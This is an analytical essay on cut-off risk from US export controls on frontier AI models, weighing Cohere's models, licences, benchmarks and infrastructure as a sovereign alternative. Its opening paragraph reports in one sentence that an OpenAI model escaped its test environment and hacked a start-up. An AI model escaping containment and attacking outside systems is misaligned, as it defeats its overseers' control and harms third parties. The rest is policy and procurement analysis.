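Congress may yet openly give the government the power to do the same thing. In July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked a start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). They were concerned about rogue AI rather than foreign users, but if the government uses such a power to shut down a hosted model, customers in Toronto will lose access along with everyone else.

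### Why it might stay rare

There is also substantial evidence on the other side. Lutnick issued only one order, covering two models, on security grounds, and withdrew it 18 days later, after Anthropic had added a safeguard. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model. No second cut-off of a model already on sale seems to have become public between July and early December. Because "is informed" letters are confidential, the bureau could in principle have stopped an unreleased model without the public knowing, but the withdrawal of a model with millions of users would be much harder to hide.

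The government also has good reasons not to cut off foreign users often. American developers earn money abroad, and a trade group that represents Amazon, Apple and Google wrote an open letter against the "unprecedented action". Rozenshtein thought at the time that officials wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. RANE's analysts said that limits on American models could help Chinese developers sell theirs. In 2025, the same administration had scrapped a Biden-era rule on exporting model weights, saying it would have stifled innovation.

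The ban may have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners. In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. He publicly welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right to drop Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't seriously frightened by the model and were using the law against a company they disliked. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If the feud was the main cause, customers of other American suppliers have less to fear. The treatment of GPT-5.6 is only partial evidence against this theory, because the government politely asked OpenAI to comply but threatened Anthropic with prosecution.

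### The recall objection

One could see the June order as a product recall, like those governments routinely order for unsafe cars and medicines, rather than as foreign policy. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a sudden, sweeping suspension as the cautious course if officials believed that the bypass could put hacking tools in foreign hands, since they could stop the export first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. Anthropic itself complained that the government was "recalling a commercial model".

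The usual objection to comparing Lutnick's order to a product recall is that a recall applies to everyone, because faulty brakes are dangerous whoever is driving. His order left Americans free to use the model, and he let American institutions have Mythos 5 back first, so the order looks like a judgement about users as well as about the product.

But the rule may have been based on nationality only because export law was the tool available. The Commerce Department had no obvious power to order a recall at home. David Sacks says the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and a withdrawal would have affected Americans too. The published accounts also don't describe Washington using the ban to extract anything from Britain, Canada or the EU. On balance, the ban looks more like a recall at the start of the affair than at the end. Reading it as a recall also weakens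 the 2025 version of Frosst's warning, in which America turns off technology for "political reasons".

It undermines his podcast claim much less, because he said only that a country might decide to cut you off, and a bank loses its model even if the reason is a safety recall. The reason for the order matters mainly for predicting the next one. If safety was the real concern, the risk of another order should rise as models become more capable, and better relations between Washington and its allies won't remove it.

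### One supplier or one country

American customers lost Fable 5 too, so one could say that the mistake was to rely on Anthropic. For the first two weeks of the ban, a second American supplier would have been enough protection. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models still worked everywhere, and a company in Ottawa with accounts at both firms did not need a Canadian supplier.

By 26 June, a second American supplier gave customers outside the United States only partial protection. On that day they could get neither Anthropic's newest models nor OpenAI's. A backup supplier is most useful when the causes of its outages are unrelated to those of the first supplier's. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of being unavailable at some point in a year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both will be unavailable at some point in the same year is 1%. If one government's decisions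 cause every outage and always affect both suppliers, the chance is 10%, and the second supplier adds no protection. The real figure for two American suppliers is somewhere in between. Older models from both companies kept running throughout, so a second American account was still worth having.

The ban may also have been shorter because Americans lost access too. Lutnick was depriving American businesses of a product they had paid for, and American customers and trade groups could write letters and go to court, while foreign governments could only ask him to lift the ban. If developers learn to check nationality, a future order could exempt Americans, which would remove much of the domestic pressure to lift it. The losses of American users in June are therefore a poor guide to who would be affected next time. They show that relying on a single supplier is risky for anyone, but people outside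 the United States face an additional risk because of how the law treats them.

### How often is "every now and again"?

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told Chandler that he expects governments to deny access more often as they start treating AI models as matters of national security. Like Frosst, he has a commercial interest in the prediction, because he sells an alternative to American cloud services. Bove, who has no such interest, also saw a lasting risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models "whenever it sees fit".

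A rough calculation shows how little the quiet months since June can tell us. If cut-offs happen at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

e^(−*rt*).

About five months passed between the return of Fable 5 and early December without another cut-off. If cut-offs happened once a month on average, the chance of a gap that long would be less than 1%, so we can rule out that rate. The chance is about 66% at one a year and about 92% at one every five years, and these figures are too close for the gap to favour either rate by much. The years before June don't help much either, because no one had sold the public a model with hacking abilities that worried the government this much.

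The difference matters to a buyer because, in the earlier example, switching paid only if it lowered the yearly chance of a cut-off by more than ten percentage points. If cut-offs average one a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 63%, and switching could easily pay. If they average one every ten years, the chance is just under 10%, so switching wouldn't pay even if it removed the risk entirely.

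Frosst's "every now and again" is not yet literally true, because the United States has shut off commercial AI models on only one occasion. His claim is stronger if it covers every kind of interruption. Between June and October, the US government withdrew two models, held back a third from foreign customers and asked developers to keep unreleased ones from a British laboratory. It reversed each decision within weeks. Foreign buyers have good reason to plan for more interruptions, though most would probably be delays to new models, which are less damaging than losing a model already in use.

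## What users lose in a cut-off, and what a weaker model costs them

A company that switches from Anthropic to Cohere uses a weaker model every working day to avoid suddenly losing a stronger one for a few weeks. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much harm a cut-off does and how much worse the replacement is. The June ban provides some evidence of that harm, though less than the alarm it caused suggests.

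### What went missing in June

Fable 5 had been on sale for about 72 hours. Few companies can test a new model, connect it to their systems and come to depend on it in three days, so most customers probably lost work they had hoped to do with it rather than work already under way. Much of the evidence of disruption in Britain and Europe comes from a conditional statement by Mark Boost of Civo, who told Chandler that organisations relying on this one model "may have experienced operational disruption, had they planned to integrate it" into their daily work. Some British business owners posted about their troubles, and one founder concluded that he shouldn't rely too heavily on AI and needed a contingency plan. Chandler doesn't name them or put a figure on their losses.

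*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports a more alarming claim by Al Carns, a British member of parliament, that British hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. They had lost access, as had everyone else. But Nolan names no hospital, and none should have let patient care depend on a model that was three days old.

Customers could also fall back on a model that was nearly as good. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models and combines the results into an "Intelligence Index", scored Fable 5 at 64.9 on launch day, about five points above the best model from any other developer. The Decoder put its improvement over Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic's customers fell back on, at 5.7%, for double the price. On 24 July, using what was evidently a harder version of the index, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 60 and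 Opus 4.8 at 56. By then Anthropic also had Opus 5, which scored 61. Customers therefore lost an advantage of about four points for 18 days, and less than seven weeks after Fable 5's launch they had another Claude model that was just as capable.

The gap on the one task a customer cares about can be larger than the average gap, and Mythos 5 is the most likely example. According to Rieger, Canada had had access to Mythos for less than two weeks when the ban began. Geist adds in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat* that the user was Canada's cyber defence agency, which got the model through Anthropic's programme for trusted partners. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, had presented this access as essential to protecting Canadian institutions.

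The agency probably lost more than a firm that used Fable 5 to draft reports. Security teams use a model like Mythos to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. If they have to stop, attackers may find those weaknesses first. The agency may also have waited longer than 18 days, because Washington still limited Mythos 5 to organisations it had approved after Fable 5 returned. No published account links a successful attack on Canada to those weeks, so the known harm is a period of greater exposure.

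The French government's advisers on AI drew the same distinction, perhaps without meaning to. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) calls Europe's dependence on foreign models a "first-order vulnerability" when it loses access to the latest ones for cybersecurity. In a footnote, however, the council concedes that the most advanced models don't necessarily bring significant productivity gains yet. Both claims can be true, because with a slightly weaker model an accountant finishes a little later or checks the work more carefully, while a defender may miss the flaw that an attacker finds.

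### How far behind Cohere is

Cohere's best general-purpose model is Command A+, released on 20 May 2026. In late November it was still the newest general-purpose model in Cohere's release notes, although the company had since launched specialised models for translation, search and reading documents. Anyone may download Command A+ and use it commercially.

Command A+ scores 6 on the current Intelligence Index, while the median for open-weight models of similar size is 23 (Artificial Analysis, *Command A+*). The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The scores just below it come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the score for DeepSeek's model comes from the announcement of the new index in October.

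| Model | Developer | Score | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 17 November |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | 17 November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | 17 November |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open weights) | DeepSeek | 32 | 27 October |
| Command A+ (open weights) | Cohere | 6 | 22 November |

The ratio between two models' scores depends on how difficult the tests are, so these scores don't show that Command A+ is a tenth as useful as Fable 5.2. In May, Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) gave the same model 37 points, level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and more than half of what Fable 5 scored three weeks later. Command A+'s score fell over the summer because Artificial Analysis replaced several tests with harder ones, and a model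 that could do many of the old tasks can do few of the new ones. An office's ordinary tasks may be easier than either set.

The index also covers much that Cohere's customers don't need. Artificial Analysis said in October that coding, science, business tasks and general knowledge each make up a quarter of it. One science test consists of research-level physics problems, which matter little to a bank that wants contracts summarised. Cohere (2026) advertises Command A+ for finding answers in a company's documents, writing database queries and analysing financial documents.

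Command A+ has one real strength for that kind of work, its low rate of made-up answers. In May it ranked first on a test of how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer. It guessed on only 14% of such questions, while GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% in November, on a revised version of the test. But Command A+ answered only 9% of all the questions correctly, so it avoided mistakes largely by declining to answer. Banks often want that from a program that searches their files, since the facts are supposed to come from the files and a confident made-up answer can be expensive.

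The same result makes the score of 6 look worse, though. Avoiding guesses counts for 5% of the index. If Command A+ did as well on the revised test as in May, avoiding guesses would give it more than four of its six points, and its few correct answers would give it nearly one more. That would leave about a point for the other eight tests, including all the business ones. But those tests are hard. On GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about professional documents, the best model in October met every requirement on only 33% of the tasks, so a model could score close to zero there and still fill in expense claims correctly.

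Cohere's own results don't settle how Command A+ compares with Claude. Cohere (2026) reports that in its North workplace software, Command A+ answered questions 20% more accurately than the company's previous reasoning model and analysed spreadsheets 32% better. On a simulation of telephone-company customer service, the score rose from 37% to 85%. These improvements are large, but they are over another Cohere model. On the company's in-house question-answering test, LLM Stats' *Cohere Agentic Question Answering* lists a score of 0.65 for Command A+ and none for any competitor. A buyer who wants to compare Command A+ with Claude on contracts will have to test both.

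There is independent evidence that plenty of office work doesn't need the best model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". They deliberately left government work out of their benchmark, which covers only the fields where they expect frontier models to matter most. That helps Cohere's case, since it sells to governments, but the benchmark does include finance, law and cybersecurity, and Cohere also sells to banks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of its staff. A better model is still worth having for work like that, because there is a lot left to improve.

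Price and speed favour Cohere. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54 for an average task in the index, while Command A+ takes three and a half minutes. Artificial Analysis lists no charge for Command A+ through Cohere's own API, but a customer who installs it privately has to pay for the GPUs and the staff to maintain them.

Much of the gap comes from choosing Command A+ rather than from running a model on one's own computers. The best models with downloadable weights scored 32 in October, so a buyer who insists on holding a copy gives up about 33 points compared with Fable 5.2. A buyer who chooses Command A+ gives up another 26. In May, VentureBeat found that Command A+ was strong for its size, particularly in mathematics, but behind the latest Chinese open models on general indexes and complex coding jobs. Some of those models may need more hardware, and some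 buyers refuse to use Chinese software, but the open-weight median of 23 suggests that size isn't the main reason Command A+ trails. Cohere seems to have accepted that customers want a choice, since its hosted Model Vault service now also runs models from DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and several others.

### Geist and Wachter on falling behind

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wrote in July 2026 that Canadians had overlooked the danger of being locked out of the most capable models while they debated who owns the data centres and whether foreign courts can reach Canadian data. Citing what had just happened to Anthropic and OpenAI, he argues that Washington now decides who gets a new frontier model, when and on what terms. Canada needs such models to defend its networks and keep its companies competitive, he says, but has no guarantee of getting them. The United States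 can therefore use access as leverage, and a country that goes without for long could end up in "the second tier of AI".

This supports Frosst's warning but not his product. Geist says that Canada won't outspend or outbuild the American giants, and that many organisations can't rely on open models alone. *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that private investors put US$286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and US$4.3 billion in Canada. But Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones on US$12.4 billion of private investment, which is probably only part of what China spends. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser in the Canadian Prime Minister's Office, told Forster that the United States and China are "in a league of their own", and that there is a good argument for placing Canada and France in the next tier.

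Geist would use trade talks instead. Washington had just declined to renew its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, so Ottawa would be negotiating anyway. He wants a legal assurance that Canadian firms will face the same security requirements as American ones and won't be excluded by nationality. Failing that, he wants Canada to have priority over other allies for access. Such a promise would not have helped Canadians on 12 June, when American customers lost the models too. It might have helped two weeks later, when Lutnick let American institutions have Mythos 5 back first. But trade agreements usually let governments set aside their obligations for national security, which was the reason Lutnick gave.

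Geist's argument is a problem for anyone selling a weaker replacement. If the danger is having to work without the best models, a company that moves everything from Claude to Command A+ puts itself in that position permanently, rather than for 18 days.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the University of Oxford, is less worried about falling behind. In an interview with Nolan, she asked whether closing the gap is worth an all-out race if European models trail American ones by only a few percentage points. She would rather Europe built smaller models, which need less electricity and smaller data centres, and formed alliances with like-minded countries. She pointed out that the fear of being left behind benefits the companies that develop the technology.

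Wachter was talking about what Europe should build, but a buyer can ask the same question. The answer was easy for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in June, when the better model scored about four points higher and cost twice as much. Her argument is harder to apply to Cohere, where the gap is 59 points, but it can still work for a particular task. If both models extract the dates from an invoice correctly, there is no gap on that task, even if one scores much higher on physics.

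The disagreement is partly about which kind of work one has in mind. Geist's best example is cyber defence, where a model's value depends on what the attackers have, and even a small lag may matter. Wachter's view fits work with a fixed standard that a model either meets or doesn't. Most of the uses Cohere advertises are closer to the second kind. But a law firm that uses AI to prepare for court, or a bank that uses it to choose investments, competes with others who may have a better model, so what counts as "good enough" changes whenever those competitors upgrade.

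### How good a replacement has to be

A simple sum shows how the daily cost of a weaker model compares with the occasional cost of a cut-off. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the frontier model yields 1 unit of value a day and the fallback 0.8. In a year with one 18-day cut-off, the customer gets

347 × 1 + 18 × 0.8 = 361.4 units,

out of a possible 365. A permanent replacement has to match that total, so it must deliver 361.4 ÷ 365, or 99.0%, of the frontier model's value every day to win on continuity alone. One cut-off of this length every year is a generous assumption, since there has been only one so far. If the customer also lost two full days of work while reconnecting its systems, the total would fall to 359.8 units and the bar to 98.6%.

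If losses are longer and more complete, a weaker replacement can match the frontier model's expected value. Suppose a customer has a 10% chance each year of losing everything for 180 days, with no fallback. It would lose an average of 18 units a year, so a replacement would need 347 ÷ 365, or 95.1%, of the frontier model's full-year value. If the 180-day loss were certain, the customer would get only 185 units from the frontier model, and a replacement would need 50.7% of its full-year value.

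All these cases follow from one formula. If *p* is the yearly chance of a cut-off, *d* its length in days and *f* the value of the fallback as a share of the frontier model's, a replacement breaks even at

1 − (*p* × *d* ÷ 365) × (1 − *f*).

The result can never be lower than *f*, even if the cut-off lasts all year, so a replacement that is worse than the fallback is never worth adopting for continuity alone, however frequent the cut-offs. In June, most Anthropic customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, which scored far above Command A+ on the index of the time. For work where that difference mattered, they had no reason to switch to Command A+ just to avoid another ban like that one. Switching for that reason would make sense only if a cut-off also removed the older models and any others the customer could use instead.

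That has not happened to a whole country's AI users, but individuals have lost more than one product for much longer than 18 days. The French AI and Digital Council gives the example of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned him in 2025, and he no longer has access to American digital services. The 50.7% figure is the right one for an organisation that thinks it could end up in his position, but probably not for a Toronto marketing agency.

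### What the sum leaves out

The sum gives every lost day the same weight. That is reasonable for a company that summarises contracts, because most of the work can wait or go to a slightly worse model. But if a hospital uses AI to help decide which emergency patients to see first, a two-hour failure on its busiest night could do more harm than a month of slow paperwork. Armed forces have the same problem, because a commander who loses access to a model during an attack can't make up the time later. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in response to the ban that the most capable models were already in use in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity.

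Organisations like these should plan for their worst day, which is a strong reason to have a system that nobody else can switch off, but not necessarily to use a weaker model all year. If the weaker model misses more warning signs, the harm to patients happens every day and is harder to notice than a sudden failure.

Some customers have data that the law or their own rules forbid them to send to an outside company. They can't use a hosted frontier model for that work, however capable it is, so a model on their own servers is clearly better, whatever the risk of a cut-off. They had this reason to buy from Cohere before June, and it would remain even if Washington promised never to cut anyone off again. Price can also matter more than continuity, since a customer that processes millions of simple documents may save more by using a small model than it would ever lose in a ban.

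The biggest omission is the option of using the frontier model on ordinary days and keeping a local one in reserve. Suppose again that the customer is certain to lose the frontier model for 180 days, and that the local model is worth 0.5 units a day. Using the local model all year yields 182.5 units. Using it only during the cut-off yields 90 units, plus 185 from the frontier model, for a total of 275. The reserve is therefore better unless keeping it ready costs more than 92.5 units, about a quarter of what the frontier model yields in an uninterrupted year.

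Keeping a local model in reserve costs money. The company needs GPUs that may stand idle for months and staff who have practised the changeover, because an untested reserve could fail when it is needed. The company can reduce the waste by giving the local model confidential or routine work every day, which puts the machines to use and keeps the staff familiar with running them. Cohere's *North 2*, the version of its workplace platform released in October, would suit such a customer because it works with other developers' models as well as Cohere's own and can run on-premises or with no outside connection.

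## Whether Cohere frees its customers from foreign control

A local model is a useful reserve only if nobody can take it away too. In *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, Nolan (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez says nobody can take away a Cohere model that a customer has installed on machines with no internet connection. If he is right, a supplier like Cohere removes the exposure to foreign control, and the third step in the case for switching holds. But the level of protection varies a good deal between Cohere's products, and its contracts give customers less security than its technology does.

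### Gomez's three tests

Writing around the time of the G7 summit in June, Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, complained that sovereignty is often just branding. He proposed three tests of whether a customer really has it:

1. The customer controls the model. It can adapt the model to its own needs and decide how and when to update it.
2. The customer controls its data. The machines are inside the country, and no outsider can get into them, even remotely.
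3. The customer can carry on alone. It can move the same system to another cloud or to its own machines, and it keeps working if outside services shut down.

Control of the model depends on how the customer got it. Anyone can download Command A+ and change it as they like, but a company that buys a private copy from one of Cohere's resellers gets stricter terms. The client licence, last updated on 20 July 2026, forbids customers to modify Cohere's products, and it defines modifying to include customising and adapting them. Yet the software in Cohere's private deployments includes tools for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the customer's own examples. The licence also excludes fine-tuned models from Cohere's protection against copyright claims, so Cohere evidently expects some customers to fine-tune. A government that wants to adapt a model to its own language and laws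 should get written permission.

Customers with a private copy install updates themselves and can choose when, but the reseller may stop supporting anyone who falls more than two updates behind. Customers of the API that Cohere hosts have less say. Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025) lets the company change the API at any time without notice and requires customers to pay for any resulting changes to their own software.

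An isolated machine in the customer's own building does best on the second test. If the customer rents a private cloud, Cohere promises only "somewhat less rigorous protection" in its documentation. Even customers who run everything themselves must tell Cohere how much they use its products, but not what for, and Cohere may audit them on ten days' notice. The licence also gives Cohere a right to access what they type, to supply the product and check that they follow the rules, but Cohere can't use that right on an isolated machine without the customer's help.

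Cohere's hosted API gives customers the least control. Cohere may use what customers send to improve its products and may share it with outside companies. Cohere says it trains models on this data only in limited circumstances, after removing identifying details and where users' settings allow it.

### If a government intervenes

The third test matters most in a cut-off, for example if Ottawa ordered Cohere one Friday evening to stop serving customers in another country, as Lutnick ordered Anthropic to do.

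A customer of the hosted API could lose access as quickly as Fable 5's customers did. Cohere may suspend the service "at any time, for any reason", and the agreement specifically mentions a regulator's demand or a change in the law. Updates and support would stop too. If the contract ended, Cohere would destroy any custom model it had trained on the customer's data, so the customer could lose months of work. The customer could not expect much compensation, because the agreement rules out claims for interrupted business or the cost of a substitute.

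Washington could interrupt the same service indirectly. Cohere may use outside cloud companies to run it, and also offers its models through Microsoft and Oracle. A company in Lyon that buys a Canadian model from Microsoft has an American supplier, which an order like the one in June could cover. Hosted customers may therefore depend on both Ottawa and Washington. The chance of a cut-off could still be lower than with Anthropic, since Ottawa has shown no wish to impose one, but that protection would come from Canada's restraint rather than Cohere's technology.

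A customer who runs the model on its own computers is in a very different position. Cohere's *Private Deployment* guide says the customer receives a licence key and a list of containers, which are packages that hold a program and nearly everything it needs to run. According to Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments*, the customer uses the key to download the containers through the servers of another company, Replicated. The customer can then copy them to any of its own machines, including ones with no outside connection. After that, the model can answer questions without contacting anyone.

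If Ottawa now gave its order, the model would keep summarising contracts, but the customer would lose new downloads and updates. A local reseller might continue to provide technical support for a while. The customer would hardly notice the difference at first, but over the months the software would become easier to attack without security updates, and the model would get out of date. Command A+ has information about events only up to April 2025, although it can process newer documents that a user gives it.

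Gomez may be right that Cohere can't switch off an isolated machine, but the contract lets Cohere withdraw the customer's right to use the software on it. The licence for reseller customers is revocable, and Cohere may suspend or end access if it reasonably decides that a customer's use might break export-control or sanctions laws. A customer whose licence ends must stop using the products immediately and delete them within five days.

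How much this matters depends on the customer. A defence ministry in a serious dispute with Canada would probably keep the model running and let Cohere sue, but a bank that has to answer to regulators and auditors would probably delete it. The licence covers customers who buy through resellers, and a large customer dealing directly with Cohere may be able to negotiate better terms. Anyone buying because of Gomez's promise should ask for a licence that stays valid after a government order.

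Customers should also ask about technical restrictions. Cohere reserves the right to build in measures against unauthorised use, and an expiry date in the software would work even offline. Cohere's installation guides don't mention an expiry date, and they describe the licence key only as a way to download the software.

Customers who have already downloaded the open weights are the safest. Cohere's *Model Card for Command A+* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, an open-source licence whose copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable. If the Canadian government made Cohere take down the download page, people who had saved a copy could still lawfully use it. They would not get later versions or help from Cohere, but they had no contract for either.

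Cohere can therefore tell a company that paid a reseller for Command A+ to delete it, but it has no such power over a company that downloaded the same model for free. A paying customer can protect itself by also keeping a free copy. It would still lose Cohere's North assistant and its search tool, Compass, because the commercial licence covers both.

Some of Cohere's downloadable models have stricter licences. Command A+ was the company's first model under Apache 2.0, according to VentureBeat. The files for the older Command R+ on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, refer to a non-commercial licence, so a bank could experiment with that model but not use it in its business.

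Open weights also don't guarantee customers a next model. In July, Frosst wrote that "this tech needs to be controlled by the people who use it" and that Cohere would keep releasing open models (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Cohere had already followed Command A+ with a smaller open-source model for programmers (Cohere, *North Mini Code*). But Cohere could stop releasing open models, or a government could make it stop, and customers would be left with a model that falls further behind each year.

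The table compares the Canadian order with two things that Washington might do.

| Intervention | Hosted by Cohere | Licensed copy on the customer's machines | Open weights on the customer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa orders Cohere to stop serving a country | Stops | Keeps running without updates, unless Cohere ends the licence | Keeps running, with no new versions from Cohere |
| Washington orders a US cloud company to stop serving a country | Stops if the service runs on that company's cloud | Keeps running | Keeps running |
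| Washington blocks sales of new Nvidia chips | Keeps running, perhaps with too little capacity | Keeps running until the chips fail or the customer needs more | Keeps running until the chips fail or the customer needs more |

A customer that runs its private copy on rented American machines is closer to the first column. It has the containers and can install them elsewhere, as Gomez's third test requires, but it needs other machines to run them on. If it has to order servers after the cut-off begins, it could wait months.

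A working model may not be enough to keep an office assistant useful, either. North finds information by connecting to a company's other software, such as its email or sales system. If a foreign supplier hosts that software and withdraws it, North can still write a letter but can't look up what the client asked for.

### Chips

Cohere says Command A+ needs one Nvidia B200 processor or two H100s. Nvidia is an American company, and Cohere is working more closely with it. In March, *Cohere to develop AI models to run on Nvidia’s chips* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Cohere would build systems for hardware that customers control directly, including Nvidia's DGX Spark computers.

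But needing only two chips is an advantage in an embargo, because the customer can afford to keep spares. Suppose each H100 has a 5% chance of failing in any year, and the customer can't buy replacements for five years. If it has only the two it needs, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fail and stop the model. If it has two spares, there is about a 4% chance that three of the four will fail and stop the model. The failure rate is invented, and a fire could destroy all four at once. Still, a small organisation could protect itself quite well for the price of two extra chips, while the owner of a model that runs on hundreds would need a much larger stockpile.

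Spares don't help a customer that wants to grow. A ministry that starts with 500 users and later wants to give the model to 20,000 will probably need more chips, and the US government can influence whether it gets them.

### The data centre in Cambridge, Ontario

Gomez has said that Cohere depends on outsiders only for chips, but the Government of Canada's *Strategic Response Fund* page confirms that the American company CoreWeave operates the federally funded data centre in Cambridge as well as building it. The Government of Canada (2025) had presented the funding as an investment in domestic computing capacity, and the later page lists "reducing reliance on foreign infrastructure" among the benefits.

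The Ontario data centre only partly frees Cohere's customers from foreign control. A senior official told The Logic that the centre would let Cohere move some of its activity north, so at least some of the work had apparently been happening in the United States. Canadian courts have more power over machines in Ontario than over machines in Texas, but CoreWeave, which runs the building, has to obey American law.

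If the US government made CoreWeave stop serving Cohere, a bank running its own copy of Command A+ would see no immediate change. Cohere would have less computing power to train its next model, and any hosted customers whose service ran in Cambridge would be offline until Cohere found other machines. Customers who hold a copy therefore depend on CoreWeave only for future improvements, if at all.

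### American investors, customers and law

Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Nvidia-backed AI firm teams up with CoreWeave for Canada's new data centre* describes Cohere as based in Toronto and San Francisco. Nvidia is an investor in Cohere as well as a supplier. Cohere names Oracle, Dell and Salesforce among the companies that trust it, and its *Mastering Private AI Deployments* addresses US federal agencies.

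All of this gives Washington influence over Cohere, though it doesn't let Washington switch off a server in Munich. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from foreign customers after Washington asked it to. Cohere runs its models on Nvidia's chips and hopes to sell to federal agencies, so it might find such a request hard to refuse. Its staff in San Francisco must also obey American law.

Cohere's licence also requires reseller customers to obey any US export controls that apply to their use, as well as Canadian, British and European ones, and Cohere may cut off a customer whose use might violate them. If the US Commerce Department decided that its rules covered some of Cohere's technology, a German company could lose its licence even if the Canadian government had done nothing. It is unclear how far those rules could apply to a Canadian company's model, and no attempt to apply them to one seems to have become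 public. The case for applying them would be especially weak for weights that anyone can already download.

Foreign shareholders could also agree to sell the company. Cohere may transfer its contracts to anyone without asking its customers, so a customer who chose a Canadian supplier could end up with an American one. Ottawa's new stake makes that less likely. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) presents the stake as a step towards digital sovereignty.

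The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. A Montreal hospital that runs Cohere's model on rented Amazon servers is therefore still exposed, though it can limit what Amazon could hand over by encrypting its files and keeping the keys. If the hospital runs the model on its own servers, no American cloud company is involved. American authorities might then approach Cohere through its San Francisco office, but Cohere would have no patient records to give them.

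### Buyers outside Canada

A manufacturer in Osaka or a court in Stuttgart that buys from a reseller on Cohere's standard terms accepts Ontario law and has to bring any lawsuit in Toronto. Cohere forbids use of its products in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and can add another by telling the customer. Japan and Germany are very unlikely to be added, but a buyer who worries about Washington because Britain's alliance with the United States didn't help it in June can't treat friendship with Canada as a guarantee.

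The EU is drafting rules that would make a supplier's nationality matter more. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty for sensitive public work in areas such as health, finance and the courts (Stan, 2026, *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*). The highest would require EU ownership and control, staff who are EU nationals, and independence from non-EU law. Cohere's shareholders will hold about 90% of the company formed by its merger with Aleph Alpha, so it would probably fail the ownership requirement, though the rules are untested. European governments already block deals on such grounds. In May the Dutch authorities stopped Kyndryl, an American company, from buying Solvinity, the cloud provider that runs the Netherlands' digital identity system.

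Gomez's tests give a different result because he doesn't ask who owns the supplier. A German court that ran Command A+ on its own isolated machines, with its own staff, could pass all three. His tests are more useful than the EU's top tier for judging the risk of a sudden cut-off, since a European company that hosts a model can also switch it off. Ownership matters more over several years, when the court needs a new version and someone outside the EU decides whether to supply it.

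### Cohere's replies

Cohere's strongest reply is that customers can take what Gomez calls "full custody" of its models. Customers who have a copy, machines to run it on and a licence that Cohere can't revoke are largely protected from sudden cut-offs. Full custody doesn't resolve the worry about later versions, to which Cohere has other replies.

Cohere is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI and launched a technology alliance in February, and Gomez calls their alliance a "practical blueprint" for countries that want advanced AI without giving up control. Cohere says the combined company will have more than 1,000 employees, with research centres and senior managers in both countries. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, is to become chief operating officer, while Gomez remains in charge.

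The merger should help German buyers. They would have engineers nearby who know the models, and the German government would have some influence over a company with a headquarters in Berlin. In a dispute with the Canadian government, much would depend on whether the German office held its own copy of the weights and had the right to keep supplying customers. The merger may leave Japanese buyers slightly worse off, because a second foreign government could restrict exports by part of the company.

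Canadian customers who don't want their own servers can avoid an American cloud company by running Cohere's models in data centres that Bell controls. On 19 June, a week after the ban began, Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026) reported that four Canadian companies, including Bell and Cohere, were partnering to build AI infrastructure in Canada. Customers would still be renting, and Bell or Cohere could still cut them off, but both companies are Canadian. The partnership doesn't help a buyer in Stuttgart, who would need a German equivalent of Bell. Gomez thinks each country should have one. He told Nolan that "domestically controlled infrastructure is the first piece of the puzzle".

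Cohere's last reply is that nobody can control everything. At an event in September, Michael Pelosi of Cohere said that Canada has to decide which parts of AI it must control and doesn't have to build them all at home (Potter, 2026, *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question*). This is sensible, and it answers critics who consider any American chip a fatal flaw. But John Weigelt of Microsoft made the same point at the same event, so it isn't much of a reason to prefer Cohere to an American cloud company.

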